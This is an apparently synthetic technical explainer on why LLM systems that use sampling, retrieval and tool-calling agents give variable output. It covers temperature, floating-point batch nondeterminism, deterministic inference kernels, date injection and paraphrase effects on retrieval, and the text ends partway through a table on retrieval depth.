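# Why language models that sample their output and use retrieved content behave unpredictably

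## What are the parts of such a system, and what does "unpredictable" mean?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. Given any piece of text, the trained model computes how likely each possible next word is. Most products in use today combine the model with other components. A sampler picks each next word at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities. A retriever searches a document collection or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. Often the model can also use ordinary software, for example to look up an order, change a database or send a payment.

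These additions make language models much more useful, but they also mean the same request can produce different results. The model may randomly pick different words the second time. The documents it retrieves may have changed since yesterday, and usually nobody has checked them before the model reads them. When the model does a task in several steps, each step starts from the results of earlier ones, so a difference in one step can change those that follow.

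Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant for a refund. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. At the start, the context contains little more than the airline's instructions and the customer's message.

### Picking the next word

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

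$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the choice more varied, while lowering it concentrates the choice on the most likely token. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the values add up to one.

Suppose the reply so far is "Your refund is", and only three tokens can come next: "approved" with a score of 2, "pending" with 1 and "denied" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "approved" rises to about 0.87.

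| Token | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| pending | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| denied | 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The sampler then draws one token. With the same input, about nine customers in a hundred would read "denied" at temperature 1, and fewer than two in a hundred at 0.5. The chosen token joins the context and the model computes new scores, so an early draw changes the odds for every later token. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for the university's programmers, gives the example of a sentence beginning "The sun is shining and the sky is". At a temperature of 0.1 the completion will probably always be "blue", while at 2.0 it may be "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today".

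Greedy decoding means always choosing the most likely token, and programmers request it by setting the temperature to zero. In theory this removes all chance, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells programmers that results at temperature 0.0 will still not be fully deterministic because of how the servers do arithmetic.

Systems keep some randomness because searching for the most probable text can produce repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared ways of picking tokens with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When they searched for the most probable continuation of a story about unicorns, the model got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next. Drawing from the full distribution instead gave gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually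 unlikely tokens add up to a good deal of probability.

Their remedy was top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The sampler rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token from the set. In the refund example, with $p$ = 0.9 and temperature 1, "denied" drops out and the other two tokens get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

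Models much newer than GPT-2 can still loop. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard mathematics and reasoning. Since then, vendors have been removing developers' control over temperature. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google ignores any temperature or top-p that a developer sets, and its future models will return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings whenever reasoning is on, and on GPT-6 Astra it is always on. According to LiteLLM, whose software relays requests to many vendors' models, Claude Fable 5.1 also rejects any temperature but the default. Users of these models can no longer follow the once-standard advice to lower the temperature for steadier answers. Google suggests writing explicit rules into the instructions instead.

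### Finding documents

A model's training data ends at some date, and it never included the airline's internal refund rules. A retriever supplies the missing information from documents. Before any questions arrive, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, the retriever ranks the passages and passes the top few to the model.

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set out the method of ranking that most systems have built on. They cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network, the encoder, mapped each passage to a list of 768 numbers, its embedding. They trained the encoder so that a question and a passage that answers it end up with similar embeddings. A second encoder does the same for the question, and the similarity of the two is their dot product:

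$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

For each passage, the retriever multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then returns the $k$ passages with the highest totals. Because embeddings capture some of a text's meaning, the retriever can match the question "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?" to a passage that mentions only "the villain Sauron", which a search for matching words would probably miss.

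A simplified example, with two numbers per embedding, shows how a small change in wording can change the ranking. The customer's question is (0.8, 0.6), the airline's current refund policy is (0.9, 0.4) and last year's policy is (0.7, 0.65). The current policy scores 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96 and the old one 0.56 + 0.39 = 0.95, so a retriever that returns one passage picks the right one. If the customer words the question a little differently and its embedding moves to (0.7, 0.7), the current policy scores 0.91 and the old one about 0.95, so the retriever gives the model last year's policy. The calculation involves no randomness, and it doesn't take into account whether a document is true or still in force.

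Embedding search also misses some answers. On a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, which leaves about one in five unanswered. BM25, the standard keyword method, reached 59.1%. Keyword search did better on a dataset where people had written the questions with the passage in front of them and so used its words. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes keyword search as often the safer choice for identifiers, such as order numbers, and proper names, and a combination of the two methods as a robust default.

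Most systems then paste the passages into the context, so the model receives them as more text in the same stream as the airline's instructions and the customer's question.

Older systems retrieve once, at a point the designer fixed. In the newer systems that Tang and colleagues describe, the model decides whether to search, what words to use, and when to stop. Sampling therefore affects retrieval, because the search query is a string of sampled tokens and a different draw can bring back different documents. Developers have also lost one way to force a search. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool use among the features that the model no longer supports. A developer can still forbid tools or leave the choice to the model, and can say in the prompt when to use a tool. The harness can also run a search before it calls the model. If the model wrongly skips a search, the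 mistake is hard to spot because the customer gets an answer either way.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a program. It consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments, for example "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. The model writes the request token by token, like any other text, and the harness carries it out. The model therefore picks the amount of a refund by the same process it uses to pick an adjective in a reply.

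An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with such tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the loop inside the company's coding agent. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the user instead. The context therefore grows with every tool call, and OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of them in a single turn.

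For the refund, the agent might look up the order, read the fare conditions that come back, search for the policy on that fare, and call the refund tool. It writes to the customer only after these steps, so the refund may already have been issued when the customer reads the reply. The run's trajectory is the full record of outputs, calls and results, in order.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

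People who call such a system unpredictable may be complaining about quite different things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and separates four properties that engineers there treat as distinct. It also defines measurable scores for each property, but the distinctions matter more here.

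One complaint is that identical runs give different results. In one example, an airline's AI agent gets the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. Two customers in the same position then get different treatment, which annoys one of them and may create a legal problem for the airline.

A system can be perfectly repeatable and still react to changes that should not matter. For example, an agent might find the right flight when one user asks for "NYC departing Friday morning", but search the wrong date when another asks for "New York City, leaving on Friday AM". A database that starts to return its fields in a different order, or its dates in a different format, can have the same effect.

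Predictability also depends on whether anyone can tell beforehand which cases will go wrong. Two agents might each complete 60% of their tasks. If one always fails on the same identifiable 40%, such as tasks involving a partner airline, its owner can send those tasks to a person. The other agent's owner can't write such a rule if it fails on a different 40% each time. An agent's stated confidence could help if it tracks success. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a code reviewer whose 90%-confident warnings are right 55% of the time. A team that automatically blocked changes based on those warnings would block good changes almost as often as it stopped bugs.

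The last complaint is that nothing limits how bad a failure can get, which may make a system unacceptable even if it rarely fails. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a target that covers only the worst outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

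These properties can easily occur separately. If the airline's index holds only last year's policy, the assistant can refuse every eligible customer in the same words. Its answers are consistent but wrong, and a lower temperature would only make them more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure gives an agent a perfect score for a task it fails on every attempt. Users of a brainstorming tool, by contrast, want its output to vary.

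Some variation between runs seems to be harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference had to come from the models. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The arguments of the tool calls also varied a good deal, but that variation showed no significant link to failure. Failure was linked to changes in which tools the agent called, or in what order. When the sequence of tools stayed nearly the same across runs, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% when it varied more.

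This result supports ignoring differences in phrasing when judging an agent, but not differences in the numbers it sends to a bank. Yagubyan's tools worked despite small variations in their input. For example, a lookup for "alice" found "Alice", and a differently worded search query could work just as well. A refund tool, however, pays whatever amount it receives. The result also comes from only 19 tasks and from models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation.

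### When output becomes action

A bad paragraph does little harm if someone reads it before relying on it, because the reader can ignore it or ask again. An action may take effect before anyone can review it. If the first run looks doubtful, running the system again does not recall an email it has already sent, and may well send another. Some actions, such as deleting a file that has no backup, cannot be undone.

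The lack of human review matters as much as the inability to undo an action. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer looks at each suggestion before it takes effect. In an unattended workflow, the output takes effect without that check. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Even when somebody is nominally in charge, an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a turn produces more than most people would check one by one.

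Vendors' advice distinguishes tools that read from tools that change things. In guidance written for the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI tells developers that an agent should stop to ask the user at a much lower level of uncertainty when using a payment tool than a search tool, and when deleting files than when searching them. Its suggested prompts for GPT-6 let the agent take reversible and read-only steps without permission, and hold it back from steps that are clearly destructive or irreversible. The distinction is sensible, but unless the harness enforces it, the model has to judge which kind of step it is about to take, and that judgement is sampled like the rest of its output.

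## Why can the same prompt give different answers with random sampling switched off?

At temperature zero the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with freely downloadable weights, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

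All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. From the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions. The model and prompt were the same every time, and random sampling was off. The model's scores differed slightly because the server did not always add the same numbers in the same order.

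### How the order of a sum can change a word

Computers usually store the numbers inside a model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it works from the left, 1004 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010:

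$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \rightarrow 1000 + 4 \rightarrow 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \rightarrow 1000 + 8 \rightarrow 1010$$

The three-digit example is close to reality, because many models run in bfloat16, which keeps eight binary digits, or a little over two decimal digits. Keeping more digits reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Thinking Machines Lab used Python's much more precise numbers to add the same eight values in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

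Every score a model computes depends on many long sums. Servers compute these sums on graphics processors (GPUs), using small programs called kernels. A GPU is most efficient when it has a lot to do at once, so the server groups requests from different customers into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Because requests join and leave the batch between tokens, its size depends on how busy the server is.

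The batch size in turn affects how a kernel divides up its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, on a GPU with two cores. If the request is alone, the kernel gives each core half of the numbers so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests there is enough work for both cores, so each core takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right. On the three-digit computer, the numbers 1000, 4, 4 and 4 add up to 1010 when the request is alone and 1000 when it shares the GPU with three others.

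Differences like this are usually harmless, because the same token still has the highest score. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) recorded such a case in *BlockLock*, when a small Qwen model answered the same question repeatedly at temperature zero. At the 280th token, one score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which reversed the order of two competing tokens. Numbers of this size are 0.125 apart in bfloat16, so this was the smallest change the format allows.

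The flipped token, like any other, affects every score that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and then ran them again on a server handling six requests a second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once they diverged, they seldom matched again.

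Many of these differences affect only the wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With Qwen3-30B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point, so average accuracy alone would not show that individual answers had changed.

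A flip can also change a tool call. When Qi and colleagues changed the make-up of the batch for 188 requests that each required a function call, the model wrote a different call for two of them, or about 1%. Such changes are part of the reason agents' benchmark results vary even at temperature zero.

Models that reason at length before they answer have more opportunities to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports measurements across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to the summary by Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, varied by up to 9%. The contest set has only 30 problems, so three changed answers are enough for a gap of that size.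 Output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens, and reasoning models diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

### Is parallel hardware the cause?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a popular explanation based on GPU hardware misses the main cause. According to this explanation, a GPU does thousands of additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish, which is different every time.

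The company agrees that rounding makes the order of addition matter. But when it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, which does the work in parallel, every result was identical to the last bit. The order in which cores finish affects a total only if the kernel uses atomic adds, in which each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it is ready. The kernels that generate text normally don't need atomic adds, since programmers have found efficient ways to combine the shares in a fixed order. A server that handled the same requests in the same batches would therefore return identical texts. In practice, the batches vary with other customers' traffic, which changes all the time and which no single user can see or control.

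If this is right, kernels that add in the same order at every batch size should remove the variation, even with the GPU as parallel as before. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels, which it calls batch-invariant, and when it repeated the Feynman test with them, all 1,000 texts were identical. By the same reasoning, output should also vary on servers with ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

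Qi and colleagues found an exception when they ran one request at a time on an NVIDIA H100, with no other traffic. In one setup, three runs produced three different texts. The slip from 24.625 to 24.5 comes from these tests. The variation disappeared when they disabled both a reduced-precision number format and the default kernel for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. They did not establish what inside the kernel was responsible, so the finishing order could still be the cause there. Batch size explains the Feynman result well, but an operator who wants repeatable output also has to check the kernels in use.

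The type of GPU can also affect the output. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications with identical inputs on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. With NVIDIA's standard software, none of the seven produced the same bits on all three GPUs. With the team's own kernels, which fix both the order and the type of arithmetic, all seven did. A cloud provider can therefore change a model's output just by moving the model to newer machines.

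### What repeatable output costs

A batch-invariant kernel can't adapt to the load. In the two-core example, it would compute (a + b) + (c + d) every time, even when four requests already keep both cores busy and the extra step only wastes time. Attention needs particular care because its sums grow with the text. Standard software picks the number of pieces to split these sums into based on the load, for example dividing 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the length of the pieces instead, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

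The company measured how much deterministic output slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a deterministic version that had an improved attention kernel.

Twelve days later the developers of SGLang, another open-source server program, announced a deterministic mode built on the same kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes 50 trials that ran prompts in changing batches. The standard mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

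These kernels slow down every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second on SGLang with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate dropped to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates text with the fast kernels, then checks the tokens of the request that needs repeatable output in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of the sums fixed. If a token fails the check, the system discards it and everything after it, then resumes from the corrected token. With LLM-42, the rate rose to 911 tokens per second.

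Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request needed checking. They also found that it rejected 45% of the fast tokens on Qwen3-30B, compared with 24% on the similarly sized Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A plausible reason for its higher rejection rate is that a rounding difference can send a token to different sub-networks.

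Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches that always have 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy entries. This works well on a busy server, but with a single active request, nearly all the work goes into the dummies and CoRun becomes slower than the batch-invariant kernels. BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, similarly gives a protected request a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size, whatever the other rows contain.

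Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually. The output changes because the server switches between kernels, or between settings of the same kernel, as the batch size changes. Their system, Detent, chooses the kernels and settings once, before the server starts, based on the expected traffic. If the actual traffic is very different, a kernel can take up to four times as long as the right choice would.

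| Method | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | standard vLLM | 62% more time |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | standard SGLang | 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | standard SGLang | 2% lower throughput, with one protected request in 11 |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 15–324% higher throughput |
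| Qi and colleagues, November 2026 | standard vLLM | 5–7% more time, in batches of four |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | standard vLLM and SGLang | 4–17% more time per token |

The models and machines differ from row to row, so the comparison is rough, but the slowdown has clearly shrunk. The modes built into vLLM and SGLang have not improved as much. In Xin and colleagues' tests, they took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

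Both programs leave these modes off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta. An earlier version of the page listed support only for NVIDIA's H and B series, and the current one adds older NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. The tested models include versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to get repeatable text even at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the program calculates noise. The program adds this noise to the token scores and picks the token with the highest result. Different seeds give varied texts, and the same seed should give the same text. But Xin and colleagues found that the seeded output changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The output stayed the same when every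 request sampled with temperature alone. So repeatable output doesn't require temperature zero if the program uses a seed and suitable kernels, and temperature zero isn't enough to guarantee it.

Much of the demand for this work comes from reinforcement learning, where a server generates answers and separate training software recomputes the probability of every token before adjusting the model. If the two add numbers in different orders, the model learns from probabilities that differ slightly from the ones used to generate its answers. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues with a small model, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 under standard settings. When the arithmetic matched, it reached 0.84.

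All these guarantees have limits. CoRun's guarantee covers changes in the other requests and their order of arrival, but a different type of GPU, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs can still change the text. *Vosti* (2026) adds that even good kernels can produce different output if the server gives them different input, for instance because it handled a stored part of the conversation differently. Only the server's operator can turn such a mode on, so customers of a hosted model have to accept whatever the vendor runs.

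### Changes the user can't see

The prompt that reaches the model may also differ from the one the user wrote. Many systems insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, varying only the date, from January to December 2024. The researchers checked that none of the questions depended on the date.

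Accuracy still varied with the date. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and nearly 8 on school mathematics, where the models write out their working. The largest gap was 14 points, for the bigger of the two gpt-oss models. No date was good for all models, or even for one model on different tests, so an evaluator can't choose one best date.

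The gap between a year's best and worst days exaggerates the usual change from day to day, so the typical spread relative to the average score is a fairer comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculated this spread for one Llama model on one set of questions. It was 0.78% for the date, 0.61% for batch size and 0.48% for the type of GPU. Rewording the system prompt in six ways also gave 0.78%. The date therefore seems to act like any other small edit to the prompt, except that it changes every midnight without the user's knowledge.

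A change to the prompt is easy to mistake for a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's standard prompt format includes the date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 38% more prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs, but the date change caused the extra differences. They held the date constant for the results they published. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same, but a hosted service may add the date on its own servers.

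Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for a week in December 2025, with temperature set to zero and reasoning switched off. Its score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points from day to day. They ran every test twice on the same day and the two scores always matched, which suggests that the date caused the variation. Matching scores on multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence than matching texts, because many small differences in the text would not change the chosen option.

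A hosted model's answers can also change because the vendor has replaced the model behind a product name, edited the hidden instructions, updated the server software or moved to different GPUs. OpenAI offers dated versions, which let a customer stay with one release of a model. The GPT-5.1 test used a dated version, and the scores still changed. When an answer changes, the customer usually can't tell whether the vendor changed something or the server was busier.

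Users of hosted models are losing greedy decoding as vendors withdraw the temperature setting. An application that switches to Gemini 3.6 Flash and still sets the temperature to zero gets sampled text and no error message. Sampling then adds to any variation from arithmetic and hidden text.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

On the school mathematics problems, SGLang's deterministic mode wrote identical text at every level of load. Xin and colleagues measured its accuracy with Qwen3-30B at 93.63%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong every time. The standard mode was about equally accurate. Fixing the order of addition determines which of two nearly tied tokens the model writes, but it doesn't ensure that this token is the better one.

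The open-weight models in the date experiment ran in a deterministic setup, but their output still changed after a trivial change to the input. Determinism guarantees the same answer only for identical prompts, so two airline customers who describe the same problem in different words may get different answers. Repeatability can also give a tester false confidence, because a hundred identical runs of one prompt reveal no more than a single run. The tester has to vary the prompt to find out how the system behaves on similar ones.

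Repeatable output is still valuable to an auditor who needs to reproduce a disputed decision, or to a programmer who wants to know whether a new version broke something. For other uses, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, think it is a mistake to start by asking whether two outputs are identical. They ask which differences survive into the next step of the process. If $\pi(y)$ stands for the properties of an output $y$ that the next step uses, two outputs are equivalent when

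$$\pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

For a refund, those properties would include the order number and the amount, but not the wording of the apology. Someone has to list the properties before the system runs, and the definition is only as good as that list. For most purposes, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would count as the same answer, but a changed function call would be much less likely to count as the same as the original.

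## How does retrieved text change the answer?

Retrieval can change the answer even when the server is deterministic and the documents stay the same. The passages the retriever finds depend on how the user words the question. The answer can also depend on how many passages there are, what order they are in, and whether they contain irrelevant or contradictory text. Real document collections also change over time, which is another source of variation.

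### Rewording the question

In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured separately how a question's wording affects the search and the model. They took questions from six public datasets and had a language model write five paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, a retriever fetched five passages from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer. They used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

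To compare the passages that two paraphrases retrieved, they used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of passages in both sets by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two paraphrases of a question each retrieve five passages and share three, there are seven different passages in total, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. If they share two, it is 2/8, or 0.25. The averages for the six datasets ranged from 0.27 to 0.52, so two wordings of a question typically shared between two and four passages.

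A larger model then judged whether pairs of answers gave the same information. The team ran this test twice. In one run, each paraphrase came with the passages retrieved for it. In the other, every paraphrase came with the passages retrieved for the original question, so only the wording of the question differed.

| Dataset | Overlap of passages (Jaccard, %) | Agreement with own passages (%) | Agreement with identical passages (%) |
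|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5 | 77.8 | 88.5 |
| HotpotQA | 46.0 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 65.5 | 76.4 |
| MuSiQue | 36.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| ELI5 | 27.1 | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| Natural Questions | 38.9 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

Giving the model identical passages raised agreement between paired answers by 9 to 22 percentage points. Between 12% and 32% of the pairs still disagreed, so the wording of the question also affected the answers.

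Search affected the answers most when the paraphrases retrieved the most different passages. On the Natural Questions dataset, the retrieved passages had an overlap below 0.2 for about a third of the questions. For these questions, 41.5% of answer pairs agreed, and giving the paraphrases identical passages raised this to 67.0%. When the overlap was above 0.5, identical passages raised agreement only from 64.9% to 69.2%.

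Average accuracy hid most of this variation, just as it hid the effects of server load. On TriviaQA, the model gave exactly the expected answer to 56% of the original questions and 55% of the paraphrases.

Some paraphrases change the meaning of a question, which makes a model's answers look inconsistent when they aren't. For example, the model that Hamman and colleagues used to paraphrase questions turned one about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. They prevented this on the four datasets with short answers by showing the paraphrasing model the correct answer. When they left this step out on HotpotQA, accuracy on the paraphrases fell from 36% to 27%.

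### Errors that vary with the phrasing

Retrieval can also change what kind of mistake a model makes. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, varying the prompt by paraphrasing it or by shuffling the answer options or the worked examples. It counted a question as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of getting the same answer. With ten versions, at least nine would have to get the same answer.

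Questions fall into three groups: those a model consistently gets right, those where it consistently makes the same mistake, and those where its answer depends on the prompt. Two models with the same accuracy can have very different proportions of each. On a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both scored about 35%, but changing the prompt changed the Llama 2 model's answers to 61% of the questions and the Llama 3 model's answers to 31%.

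The researchers then added keyword retrieval from Wikipedia on two datasets, and more questions got consistently correct answers. However, the remaining errors shifted from consistent mistakes to answers that varied with the phrasing. Paraphrasing changed the retrieved document most often for the questions whose answers varied.

A likely explanation is that, without retrieval, a model that learned a false claim in training repeats it however the question is worded. With retrieval, some wordings bring up a passage that corrects the claim and others don't. This helps the users who now get the right answer, and a user who asks twice may notice that something is wrong. But a tester who tries only one wording could easily miss the error. Ganesh and colleagues didn't check whether their automatic paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the variation may come from paraphrases that asked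 something different.

### Training a model to answer consistently

Hamman and colleagues also trained models to give the same information whatever the wording. Their method uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer that resembles the answers to other paraphrases of the same question. If $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$, and there are $n$ paraphrases with $g$ answers each, the reward is

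$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

The function sim measures how many words or short phrases two answers have in common. With six paraphrases and four answers to each, the formula compares every answer with the 20 answers to the other five paraphrases and averages the scores. To save time, the team compared each answer with only three others, chosen at random. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

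For the four datasets with short answers, they added a reward for being correct. For ELI5 and Natural Questions, which call for longer answers, they rewarded agreement alone. A model could earn that reward by giving the same vague answer to everything, so they added a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

| Dataset | Agreement before → after (%) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
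| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56 → 77 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 → 73.6 | 37 → 45 |
| 2Wiki | 65.5 → 77.8 | 28 → 39 |
| MuSiQue | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8 → 23 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74 → 78 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61 → 59 |

The accuracy figures for the first four datasets count exact matches, while a language model judged the longer answers in the last two. The large accuracy gains on short answers came partly from rewarding the model for correct answers. On Natural Questions, where the model had no such reward, agreement rose but accuracy fell slightly, so consistency training does not always improve accuracy.

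The method trains only the model that writes the answer, so it also works when another company runs the search engine. Some of the effect carried over to new material. Training on Natural Questions raised agreement on ELI5 from 62.8% to 69.5%. The team tested only small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the method requires access to a model's weights.

### Is approximate search random?

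Comparing a question with every passage in a large index is slow, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. Some systems sort the passages into clusters in advance and search only the clusters closest to the question. Others link similar passages and follow the links towards the best match. Either method can miss the best passage. Building the index also involves random choices, such as where to start the clusters, so approximate search is an obvious possible cause when results vary.

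Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* by building several types of index from saved embeddings, five times each, and running the same queries on every copy. With random seeds fixed, all five copies of each index returned the same documents in the same order, whether the search ran on ordinary processors, on a GPU or across four machines. Approximate search therefore makes the same mistakes every time if the seed is fixed, but an operator who rebuilds an index without a fixed seed can't count on the same result.

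The choice of embedding model mattered far more. Wang and colleagues gave three models the same 5,000 documents and used exact search, which compares the query with every document. For the same query, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents. An airline that upgrades its embedding model may therefore change about half of the documents it retrieves, even if its policies stay the same.

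Live search products can be much less repeatable than these controlled tests. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-generated search answers on Reddit, repeated queries and compared the sources. Two runs returned identical sources in 41.8% of comparisons for large communities and 24.6% for small ones. Outside observers can't easily tell whether the index, new posts or a change in the search query caused the differences.

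### How many documents should the model get?

Retrieving more documents makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text to read. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) measured both effects on 500 questions about Wikipedia articles. The quality score below is F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the expected one on a scale from 0 to 1.

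| Passages retrieved | Right source found (%) | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 0.474 |
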